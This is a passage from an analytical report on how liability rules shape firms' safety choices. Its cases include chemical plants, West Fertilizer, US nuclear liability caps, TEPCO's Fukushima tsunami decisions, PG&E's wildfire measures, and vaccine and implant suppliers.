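| States with and without strict liability, allowing for their industries | More than twice as many |
| The same, also allowing for fixed differences between states | About 40% more |
| Allowing for why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

Alberini and Austin prefer the last estimate. States with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison makes the law look like a cause of the spills and injuries it was meant to prevent. They therefore predicted which states would adopt it, from past spills, education, politics and other factors, and used the prediction in place of the law. This works only if these factors have no separate effect on injuries, which is hard to believe of past injuries. Among states that already had strict liability, injuries fell by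 only about 10% over five years. In the journal version, Alberini and Austin (2002) still concluded that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe. That is plausible, but their estimate is weak evidence for it because its sign depends on the method.

Alberini and Austin also found that in states with strict liability, having 1% more small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.2% more injuries, while the number of large plants made no difference. In states where victims had to prove negligence, injuries rose with the number of large plants instead. Alberini and Austin take this as a sign that large firms had handed risky work to small ones that could not pay damages. In one case they cite, Allied Chemical contracted out the making of Kepone, a toxic pesticide, in 1973 to a small company run by two former Allied employees. The EPA later fined the small company $3.8m for contaminating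 its surroundings, but by then the company was worth $32.

The statistics fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if no work had moved and large plants had become safer. In that case, liability would have worked as intended on the firms that could pay. The study also counted plants rather than companies, and a small plant can belong to a rich owner. The Texas bond rule and the sales of old oil wells are better evidence that assets affect who does the dangerous work, because researchers could follow individual firms in those cases.

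### A million dollars of insurance

The Risk Management Program gives researchers a record of accidents at about 12,000 US plants. Each plant must plan for its worst case and report its serious accidents from the previous five years. In 2016 the EPA counted more than 1,500 accidents over ten years, or about one a year for every 80 plants. They killed nearly 60 people and caused more than $2bn in property damage. Researchers can use these records to study ordinary accidents, but can learn little from them about another Bhopal. Cohn and Deryugina found a link between spills and low cash flow, which is a reason to look for the same pattern in chemical accidents.

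One of the plants in the program belonged to the West Fertilizer Company, in the town of West, Texas. The company had filed a plan for its ammonia, in which the worst case was a brief leak that would hurt nobody. It also kept tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode but that the program does not cover, in wooden bins. On April 17, 2013, the building caught fire and the fertiliser exploded, killing 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The blast injured more than 260 others and wrecked homes, schools and a nursing home.

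The company had $1m of liability insurance. Insured losses from the explosion were about $230m, so the policy would have covered about 0.4% of them. Texas did not require the company to carry any liability insurance. An earlier insurer had dropped the company after it failed to act on safety recommendations, but it found another.

West Fertilizer was judgment-proof, so it had little financial reason to pay for fireproof bins or a sprinkler system that would mostly have protected other people. Many victims sued the larger companies that had made the fertiliser, and these companies eventually settled. They had the money to pay, but they did not control how West Fertilizer stored the fertiliser.

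### The rules in late 2026

After the explosion, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, which led to stricter Risk Management Program rules in 2017. The EPA repealed several major parts of those rules in 2019, under President Trump, and issued a new set in 2024, under President Biden. Most of the 2024 requirements do not take effect until May 2027, and they may never do so, because the EPA proposed in February 2026 to cut them back. The proposal would also narrow the requirement that some plants study safer technologies, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In such a study, engineers would ask whether a plant needs a large tank of a toxic chemical. Court challenges to the 2024 rule have been on hold since March 2025, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026). The public comment period had closed by August, and Spencer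 Fane's *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026) projected a final rule later in the year.

Other protections are weakening too. In October 2026 the EPA extended the deadline for plants that could seriously pollute rivers and coasts to plan for a worst-case spill, from June 2027 to June 2030 (Carter, 2026, *EPA Spill Rule*). The Trump administration also moved to abolish the Chemical Safety Board before a spill killed 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). The spill followed the failure of a storage tank in Longview, Washington, in May 2026.

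The EPA expects its proposal to save companies about $240m a year, according to figures published by the Office of Management and Budget. That is more than the roughly $200m of property damage that accidents at these plants caused in an average year before 2016. The 2024 rule would therefore be hard to justify by the property damage in a typical year, so the case for it has to rest on preventing deaths and injuries, and disasters too rare to appear in a ten-year record. The 2024 rule would not have required West Fertilizer to buy more insurance, and it still does not cover ammonium nitrate.

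## How do nuclear operators behave when their liability is capped, and when it is not?

Texas did not require West Fertilizer to carry any liability insurance, even though the company stored explosive fertiliser beside a town. US nuclear reactor owners, by contrast, must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, and must help pay if anyone else's reactor has a serious accident. In return, federal law caps their liability. Japanese law sets no cap, so the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was liable for all the damage when three of its reactors melted down in 2011. If liability were the main reason nuclear operators take care, Japanese operators should have been more careful than American ones.

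### How the US cap works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when supporters of nuclear power generally said that companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The table shows who would pay for an accident at a large reactor today, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount per accident |
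|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500m |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, equally per reactor | Up to $158m per reactor, or $15bn in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.8bn in total |
| Anything above $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise | Not fixed |

Reactor owners make shared payments only after an accident uses up the private insurance. Each owner then pays the same amount per reactor, whoever was at fault. No owner has to pay more than $24.7m per reactor in any year, so the full payment takes almost seven years. The annual limit protects the owners' finances but may delay compensation.

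The ceiling changes with inflation, the number of reactors and the amount of insurance available. The required private insurance rose from $450m to $500m in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Later that year Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

No accident has yet used up the private insurance. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After a much worse accident, Congress would have to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Residents cannot insure themselves against the shortfall,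 because ordinary US property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

Reactors below 100 megawatts get easier terms. Their owners are exempt from the shared payments and need at most $74m of insurance, which could cover a plant with six such reactors. The government would pay any further damages up to a limit of $560m.

### One defendant for every claim

Under the Act, the reactor's owner must take on all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was at fault, and they are more likely to win. The owner also cannot pass the liability to a poorer contractor, as the oil company in Brooks's example could. But suppliers have less reason to make safe equipment unless their customers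 insist on it.

European law is similar. The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, makes the operator alone liable for an accident, whether or not it was at fault. Since 2022 it has required member countries to set that liability at €700m or more per accident, and public money can provide further compensation. Germany does not cap the operator's liability.

The US also belongs to a separate convention under which countries help pay for one another's nuclear accidents. Congress required nuclear suppliers, rather than reactor owners, to pay the US contribution. In early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide the cost among the suppliers.

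### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay for harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell published an estimate of the subsidy's size in 1990, and Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes argued in 1998 that the estimate was far too high. Estimates are likely to differ widely, because they depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. The table gives the expected harm above the $16.3bn ceiling, per reactor per year, for a range of assumptions.

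| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | If it does $50bn of harm | If it does $200bn of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $3.4m | $18.4m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $340,000 | $1.8m |
| 1 in 1 million | $34,000 | $180,000 |

The largest figure is more than 500 times the smallest, and insurance prices do little to narrow the range. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1m a year for $500m of cover. That price would imply a claim about once in 450 years if insurers charged only for expected claims and every claim used up the whole policy. But the premium also has to cover smaller claims and the insurers' own costs, so it is little help in estimating the chance of a loss a hundred times larger than the policy.

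The size of the subsidy also depends on what would happen without the Act. Suppose a company with one reactor and $10bn of assets causes $100bn of harm. Without the Act or any insurance, victims could collect at most $10bn. With the Act, they can collect $16.3bn, but the company pays only about $166m of that, less than 2% of what it would otherwise have lost. Its insurers and the owners of other reactors pay the rest. The Act therefore removes most of the incentive that liability gives the owner to prevent the accident.

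### Why a capped operator might still take care

An owner also stands to lose its reactor in an accident. Dubin and Rothwell observe in *Preparing for the Improbable* that Three Mile Island showed an accident can cost the owner more than the public. Fear of losing the plant is therefore a good substitute for liability in accidents of that kind. It is a poor substitute in accidents like Chernobyl in 1986, where the damage outside the plant was enormous.

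Insurance weakens this fear somewhat. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners could not afford to clean up their own sites, and it now makes them carry at least $1.06bn of property insurance at each. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a mutual, which means that its customers own it. Each customer shares in the others' losses and so has a reason to want NEIL to inspect them carefully. (Trout would like frontier AI developers to form a similar mutual.)

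For an owner, losing income is a more immediate worry than losing the plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. If the NRC closed it for six months, the owner would lose about $175m in sales, slightly more than its shared payment after a catastrophe. Long closures are also far more common than catastrophes.

Some safety spending makes sense only with motives like these. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalls that the owner of the two Susquehanna reactors in Pennsylvania spent about $100m (in 1990 dollars) on a fifth emergency generator. At a 7% cost of capital, that is $7m a year. Even at today's rates, an accident would cost the owner only $332m in shared payments for the two reactors. Avoiding those payments alone would justify the generator only if it cut the yearly chance of a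 catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which is far more than the whole risk. If the owner also expected to lose a plant worth $5bn, the generator would still have to prevent an accident about once every 760 years. The company probably had another reason, such as pressure from regulators or a wish to keep the reactors running while it repaired another generator.

There is some direct evidence that licensing affects safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. Reviews tended to take longer when state governments took part. Longer reviews may have made owners fix more problems, but the reactors that received them may also have been safer anyway.

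The US government relies on penalties instead of liability at its own nuclear sites. The Department of Energy pays all the damages its contractors owe, up to $16.6bn per accident. It can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

### Owners who inspect one another

The shared payments give a reactor's owner little reason to improve its own safety. Suppose an owner halves a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of a catastrophe at its only reactor. It saves about $8,300 a year in expected payments, but the owners of the other 94 reactors save the same amount for each of theirs, so nearly all the savings go to other companies. Dubin and Rothwell found that charging owners according to their reactors' risk would produce more safety than charging them equally.

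But the same arrangement gives owners a reason to watch one another. Public opinion does too, because an accident at one plant can lead to new rules or closures at all of them. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect and rate their plants. Many of its inspectors come from other utilities. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the way one owner's accident can harm the rest.

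Chemical companies had a similar motive for Responsible Care, which for years had no outside inspections and expelled nobody. INPO, by contrast, inspects every plant and shows chief executives how their plants compare with others, and the NRC can close a plant whose owner ignores INPO's warnings. The commission that investigated the Macondo blowout wanted oil companies to copy this model. Unplanned shutdowns at US reactors became much rarer in the two decades after INPO began its work. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much of the decline was due to INPO.

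### What happened when reactors had to compete

Until the late 1990s, most US reactors belonged to utilities. Regulators set these utilities' prices, which depended little on how well the reactors ran. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

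*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare several measures of safety at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also generated more electricity. Hausman's summary of the research, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor that has to shut down earns nothing, and its owner can no longer count on regulated prices to make up the loss.

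The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined one of the main measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns. Correcting problems in the data and methods made the effect much smaller, and leaving out 2008 and 2009 made it statistically insignificant. The sales therefore probably did not make reactors less safe, but it is uncertain whether the sales made reactors safer.

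The liability cap applied both before and after the reactors were sold, so these studies cannot isolate its effect. They suggest that owners under a cap respond to losses they expect often. An emergency shutdown costs an owner money the same day, but a wall against a flood that may come once in ten thousand years almost never saves a day's production, so competition gives the owner little reason to build it.

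### TEPCO and the 15.7-metre wave

At Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the plant's sea-level mark. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 metres. In 2002 a government panel of leading seismologists concluded that an earthquake capable of causing a great tsunami could strike anywhere along a deep trench off the coast, including the part off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. The panel put the chance at about 6% in 30 years for a given stretch of the trench. The government body it worked for later gave that figure a fairly low confidence rating.

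According to a Tokyo High Court judgment, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate the height of the tsunami such an earthquake would cause. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator eventually let the company treat the matter as a research topic.

In 2006 the regulator told operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's engineers expected the reviewers to insist on the panel's view, so they commissioned a calculation based on it. In March 2008 the calculation gave an estimated tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres, which would put part of the site around the reactors under more than 5 metres of water.

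In June 2008 the engineers showed this estimate to the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and everyone at the meeting was startled. Keeping the water out might take a 10-metre wall on ground already 10 metres above sea level. In July he decided to have Japan's civil engineering society study the question first, which would take about three years. A staff paper proposed taking whatever measures were possible in the meantime. The following February, a manager told a meeting of senior executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked him why they thought so.

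By September 2009, Japan Atomic Power, which ran another plant on the same coast, had built an earth bank and installed watertight doors and shutters, although the court found that these did not make the buildings fully watertight. TEPCO had built no defences against a wave higher than 10 metres when the tsunami came on March 11, 2011. The water knocked out the power that ran the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

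### Would full liability have justified a sea wall?

Shareholders who later sued TEPCO's executives put the cost of the accident at ¥23.4tn. If TEPCO had expected to pay all of it, the value of preventing such a flood would have depended on which estimate of its likelihood the company believed.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance | Yearly value of preventing the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Study for TEPCO, 2004 | Just under 1 in 100,000 | About ¥0.2bn |
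| Updated study, delivered after the accident | Just under 1 in 10,000 | About ¥2.3bn |
| Government panel, 2002 | About 1 in 485 | Up to ¥48bn |

The studies estimated the chance of a 10-metre wave at the plant. The panel estimated the chance of the earthquake, which would not always have flooded the plant, so the last figure is an upper limit.

None of these figures would have justified closing the plant. TEPCO would probably have had to close its second Fukushima plant too, because the same calculation showed water reaching its main buildings. Together the two plants supplied about 23% of the region's electricity, or roughly 66bn kilowatt-hours a year. Replacing that with power from other stations would have added about ¥6 to ¥11 per kilowatt-hour in fuel costs, or ¥400bn to ¥700bn a year. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost far less, and at the panel's odds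 they would almost certainly have been worth buying. TEPCO's choice therefore depended mainly on how likely it thought the wave was. Its engineers wanted defences mainly to get through the regulator's review, and even they did not think the danger was urgent.

### Who paid for Fukushima?

Japanese law made TEPCO strictly liable without limit, but TEPCO could not pay. In January 2026 it expected compensation to total ¥13.67tn (about $86bn), according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). Its stock market value was about ¥1tn in April 2026. Before the accident it had been a few times higher, but still far less than the compensation.

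The government therefore set up a fund in 2011 to give TEPCO money to compensate the victims, and took control of the company the next year. TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without this support, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. Shareholders lost most of their money, but the rescue let them keep their shares. Trout uses the term charity hazard for the prospect of a bailout, which weakens a firm's reason to take care by limiting what it can lose.

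By March 2024 TEPCO had paid back ¥780bn through a special levy, but its notices show that it was still receiving money from the fund in November 2026. Japan's Board of Audit estimated the same month that the state would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price did not change (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026).

Many evacuees also went to court. In January 2026 Japan's Supreme Court made eight appeal rulings final, in cases that had involved about 1,900 people (MEXT, *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について*, 2026). In September an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90m to some of a group of 221 evacuees, who had asked for ¥2.9bn. It rejected their claim against the government, as courts have done since a Supreme Court ruling in 2022 (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026).

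### The suit against the executives

In 2012 more than 40 shareholders sued five former TEPCO executives, eventually demanding that they pay the company ¥22tn, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. Ten years later the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay ¥13.3tn. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that TEPCO could have finished suitable defences in about two years, and that TEPCO and other utilities had already made some rooms watertight. The four executives could not pay such a sum, so they too were judgment-proof.

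In June 2025 the High Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that if the danger had been clear enough to require action, the executives would have had to close the plant, because a wave could have come while workers were still building the defences. The executives therefore needed evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown to the government, local authorities and customers. The 2002 assessment was not that strong, and none of the outside experts and regulators TEPCO consulted had treated the danger as urgent. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. In a separate criminal case, the Supreme Court had made the acquittal of two former executives final in March 2025, TerraDaily reported.

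The High Court's test is hard to reconcile with pricing a risk, because a danger too uncertain to justify a shutdown can still justify watertight doors. The judges considered this objection, but replied that engineers facing a 15-metre wave would have started with a sea wall and would not have relied on watertight buildings alone. On the court's view, an executive who doubts an alarming estimate can commission another study and keep the plant running without being held liable.

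TEPCO was strictly liable, but its directors owed damages only if they had been at fault. The High Court held that the danger of the plant did not justify relaxing that requirement, though it said courts should expect more foresight from nuclear executives after Fukushima.

### Does the cap matter?

Fukushima shows that unlimited liability is not enough to make an operator careful, and Japanese law has not kept operators honest about earthquakes since then. In September 2026, two top executives at a Japanese nuclear operator resigned during a scandal over tampered earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

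But we can't conclude from Fukushima that caps are harmless, because Japan and the US differ in their regulators, their coastlines and much else, and one disaster is not enough to separate the effects of these differences. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a US accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8bn, while damages to the public at Fukushima have exceeded $90bn. If a US accident did as much damage, nearly half of it would go uncompensated unless Congress stepped in.

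A cap might also have changed little for TEPCO, because a meltdown would have ruined its owners even if they had owed the public nothing. The shareholders' lawyers put the cost of cleaning up and dismantling the plant at up to ¥8tn, more than the company was worth.

A liability cap changes an owner's incentives more if the owner could otherwise pay for the damage. Suppose liability is capped at $0.2bn, and an accident does $100bn of harm to the public and destroys the owner's $5bn plant. An owner worth $6bn loses $5.2bn with the cap and $6bn without it, so the cap hardly changes its incentives. An owner worth $150bn also loses $5.2bn with the cap, but would lose $105bn without it, so the cap removes 95% of its financial reason to prevent the accident.

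## When has the threat of large damages changed behaviour sharply?

TEPCO owed damages for Fukushima whether or not it had been careless, and California's private electric utilities are in much the same position. Since 1999, courts there have made them pay for property their equipment destroys, even if they did nothing wrong. This is called inverse condemnation, because it extends the rule that a government must pay for property it takes or damages. TEPCO had never paid for a tsunami before Fukushima, but Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, faced claims for one fire after another, and within a few years it had changed how it runs its power lines.

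### PG&E's fires and what it did about them

PG&E's equipment started many of the fires that swept northern California in October 2017. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of its oldest lines broke, and the resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of $30bn in wildfire liabilities, according to *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025). It emerged in 2020 after promising individual victims $13.5bn, half of it in its own shares. The trust holding this money has not been able to pay the victims' claims in full.

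PG&E began cutting off power to whole districts when it expected dangerous winds. In October 2019 it left hundreds of thousands of customers without electricity, some of them for days. It cleared all vegetation within 12 feet of some lines, where state law requires four. In 2021 it tried fast-trip settings, which make a line's existing safety switches more sensitive on dangerous days. The current then stops almost as soon as a branch touches the wire. PG&E also plans to bury 10,000 miles of line.

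Warner and colleagues measured how well these methods worked on 767 circuits (branches of the network) that run through areas of high fire danger. They trained a model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate each circuit's daily chance of starting a fire without the new measures, then compared circuits and days with similar risk. PG&E had not prioritised its most dangerous circuits when it cleared trees, which was a failing but gave the researchers similar circuits to compare.

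| Measure | Fires started by trees touching lines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% fewer on dangerous days (range 67 to 90%) | More short-notice outages |
| Planned shutoffs | None while the power is off (assumed) | Long outages for customers |
| Extra tree clearing | 48% fewer on dangerous days (range 3 to 73%) | Crews must return as trees grow back |
| Burying lines | None (assumed) | $4.3m a mile in 2020, projected to fall to $2.8m in 2026 |

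Without these measures, trees would have started about 4.5 times as many fires in high-risk areas in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings produced about 80% of the reduction. The 82% figure comes from the narrowest comparison, which covers only dangerous days on closely matched circuits. Across all circuits and all days, the estimated drop was 32%, which could be due to chance. The narrow comparison is fairer because PG&E turns the settings on when fires are most likely, but other things may also have changed between the earlier and later years. The study also covers only local distribution lines, whereas the Camp Fire began on a high-voltage transmission line.

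Fast-trip settings were also the cheapest way to save a building, even after counting the cost of outages. Warner and colleagues estimate that settings and shutoffs together could match the risk reduction from PG&E's burial plan with little or no burying, and save about $30bn. (They count only burned buildings, not deaths or smoke.)

PG&E still has a reason to prefer burying its power lines. Regulators let a utility earn a return on the equipment it buys, often 1 to 5 percentage points above what its investors require. If shareholders financed half of a 10,000-mile programme at $2.8m a mile, they would put up $14bn, and the extra return would be worth $140m to $700m a year. Liability gives PG&E a reason to prevent fires, but its customers pay for most of the prevention, so it has little reason to look for the cheapest method.

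The shutoffs have a similar problem, because a company that owes damages for a fire but very little for a blackout will tend to turn the power off too often. PG&E is in that position, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit by customers who had lost power in 2019.

### What made PG&E act?

Neither the liability rule alone nor criminal probation can explain the change. The rule was almost twenty years old when PG&E went bankrupt. The probation began in January 2017, before the fires that bankrupted the company, after a jury convicted PG&E of safety crimes following a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. The judge later ordered the company to obey tree-clearing laws and to pay no dividends until it did. When the probation ended in 2022, he wrote that it had failed to reform PG&E.

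By 2019, though, PG&E knew what a bad fire season could cost, and its shareholders had reason to think they would bear the cost. In 2017 regulators had refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers for $379m of costs from the 2007 fires. In 2018 the state also began requiring detailed wildfire plans from utilities, and it usually lets them recover approved spending from customers. Warner and colleagues put the wildfire spending of California's three largest private utilities at $9bn a year, almost twice the 2020 figure. PNNL's *Burn Rate Wildfire and Energy Affordability* (2026) calls wildfire a major driver of electricity rates. Since customers usually pay for it, this spending is poor evidence of what shareholders would give up to avoid damages.

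Fast-trip settings are better evidence, because a company that cared only about its regulated profits would have had little reason to adopt them. They annoy customers and add little to the equipment on which PG&E earns a return. But they use switches that were already on the lines, so PG&E could presumably have tried something similar before 2017.

Other utilities seem to have responded more to having paid for a fire than to the law. The Hamilton Project (2024) reported that most US utilities had not visibly taken even basic precautions unless they had already caused a costly wildfire. San Diego Gas & Electric adopted planned shutoffs after its own fires, years before PG&E did. More than four years after PG&E's bankruptcy, Hawaiian Electric still had no such programme when one of its lines started the fire that destroyed Lahaina in August 2023. But regulators also become stricter after a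 fire, so this pattern doesn't prove that liability was the cause.

### A fund to keep utilities solvent

In July 2019 California created a fund of about $21bn to pay claims from fires that utilities start. Shareholders and customers each contribute half. If regulators decide that a utility acted reasonably, it does not have to repay the fund. Otherwise it must repay, but its repayments over three years are normally capped at 20% of its shareholders' investment in its lines. The cap does not apply if the utility showed conscious or wilful disregard for safety.

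If shareholders have $20bn invested in a utility's lines, the most it has to repay the fund is $4bn. A utility that carelessly starts a fire would then repay 40% of the money if the fire costs the fund $10bn, but only 20% if it costs $20bn. The fund therefore most weakens the incentive to prevent the largest fires, much as a liability cap does. PG&E still introduced fast-trip settings two years after the fund began, perhaps because it could have lost its licence after another disaster.

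In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles. Plaintiffs blame equipment belonging to Southern California Edison, and their claims threatened to use up the fund. In September 2025 the legislature agreed to add $18bn to the fund, again split between shareholders and customers. It also barred the utilities from earning a shareholder return on $6bn of wildfire investment, which should slightly weaken their preference for expensive projects.

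### Vaccine makers raised prices or left

Several vaccine makers responded to the threat of damages by leaving the market, which a utility cannot easily do. In the early 1980s, American parents began to sue the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), claiming that it had caused brain damage. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, by Polinsky and Shavell, cites research by the economist Richard Manning that found makers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980, and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. In 1984 plaintiffs claimed $1.3bn, more than 20 times the value of that year's sales at $2.80 a dose, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019).

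By the end of 1985 only one company still made pertussis vaccine in the US, according to NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025). The account mentions low profit margins as well as lawsuits, so lawsuits may not explain every company's departure. Lederle, which stayed, charged as much as $11.40 a dose in 1986, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

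These firms certainly took liability into account when deciding what to charge for the vaccine and whether to sell it at all. But Manning found that the vaccine itself stayed essentially the same. Makers could not quickly develop and license a safer version, so they could only raise prices or stop selling. Stopping left children exposed to the diseases, and a company that no longer makes a vaccine does not owe damages to a child who later catches whooping cough.

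Congress passed a law in 1986 that replaced most of the lawsuits with a no-fault compensation scheme, which began in 1988. Families must apply to the scheme before they can sue, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. A maker is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

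The tax on DTP was $4.56 a dose. At first Lederle also kept its own surcharge of $2.62, which it said would stay until lawsuits declined, Pink Sheet reported. It later cut its list price to $5.41, bringing the cost of a dose to $9.97 with the tax, 13% less than in 1986. Lederle attributed the cut to the fall in lawsuits, though it had an interest in defending the scheme. Buyers still paid for injuries through the tax, but makers no longer had to guess what a jury might award.

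### DuPont stops selling plastic for implants

Liability can also drive a firm out of a market even if it does not make the dangerous product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's plastic. The joints began breaking up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money.

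*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40m. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from the joints. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

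Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell among US firms relative to foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Weaker demand for implants therefore probably does not explain the whole drop. DuPont and the other suppliers did not become less inventive, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1bn a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failed implants.

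In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. That timing is consistent with the law having worked, though other things may have contributed.

DuPont had kept using C8, a far more serious risk, when there were large profits at stake. Giving up implants cost it almost nothing.

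### Does product liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability, meaning a maker's liability to its own customers, often does little for safety. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986, but fatal accidents did not fall any faster. A study of car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect from liability. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that for many widely sold products, regulators and customers worried about safety already provide most of the safety that liability could. They also estimate that delivering a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

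Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies are too few and too crude to support such a conclusion. They also consider aircraft and vaccines atypical, because plane makers must prevent crashes to sell planes at all and biology limits how far makers can redesign a vaccine. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms ranked liability above regulation and reputation as an influence on product design, although they often could not tell what the courts wanted.

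Later evidence partly supports both sides. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. When patients brought mass lawsuits over a type of device, the firm they sued became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and the rate of new products recovered soon afterwards. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during or after the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. But the firms also filed more safety patents during the lawsuits, which suggests that liability can improve products when the firm being sued controls the design.

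Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that moderate liability costs are associated with more research and development, but very high costs with less. When costs are very high, a firm's best choice is often to withdraw a product or never launch it. Viscusi's evidence is mostly correlational, but the implant and vaccine cases fit it.

Viscusi also describes how juries can punish firms for weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefits. Chrysler made this comparison for a safer door latch and decided against the change, and a jury later awarded $250m in punitive damages. In experiments, mock jurors punished a company for such an analysis even when it used the government's own method and placed a high value on a life. A firm that expects this has a reason not to write its calculations down, or not to make them. This may help explain why nobody seems to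 have quantified the risks at Macondo.

The dispute matters less for catastrophes than for ordinary products, because most victims of a catastrophe are strangers to the firm. Even Polinsky and Shavell say the argument for liability is stronger in such cases.

### Why these firms reacted

All of these firms could see from actual events that they might be sued. A PG&E circuit in fire-prone country starts a fire about once every three years, vaccine makers received hundreds of lawsuits, and suppliers could see what was happening to DuPont. Claimants also knew whom to sue, because the cause of a fire was usually clear and patients knew whose product they had received, even where the medical evidence was weak. The defendants also had enough money to be worth suing.

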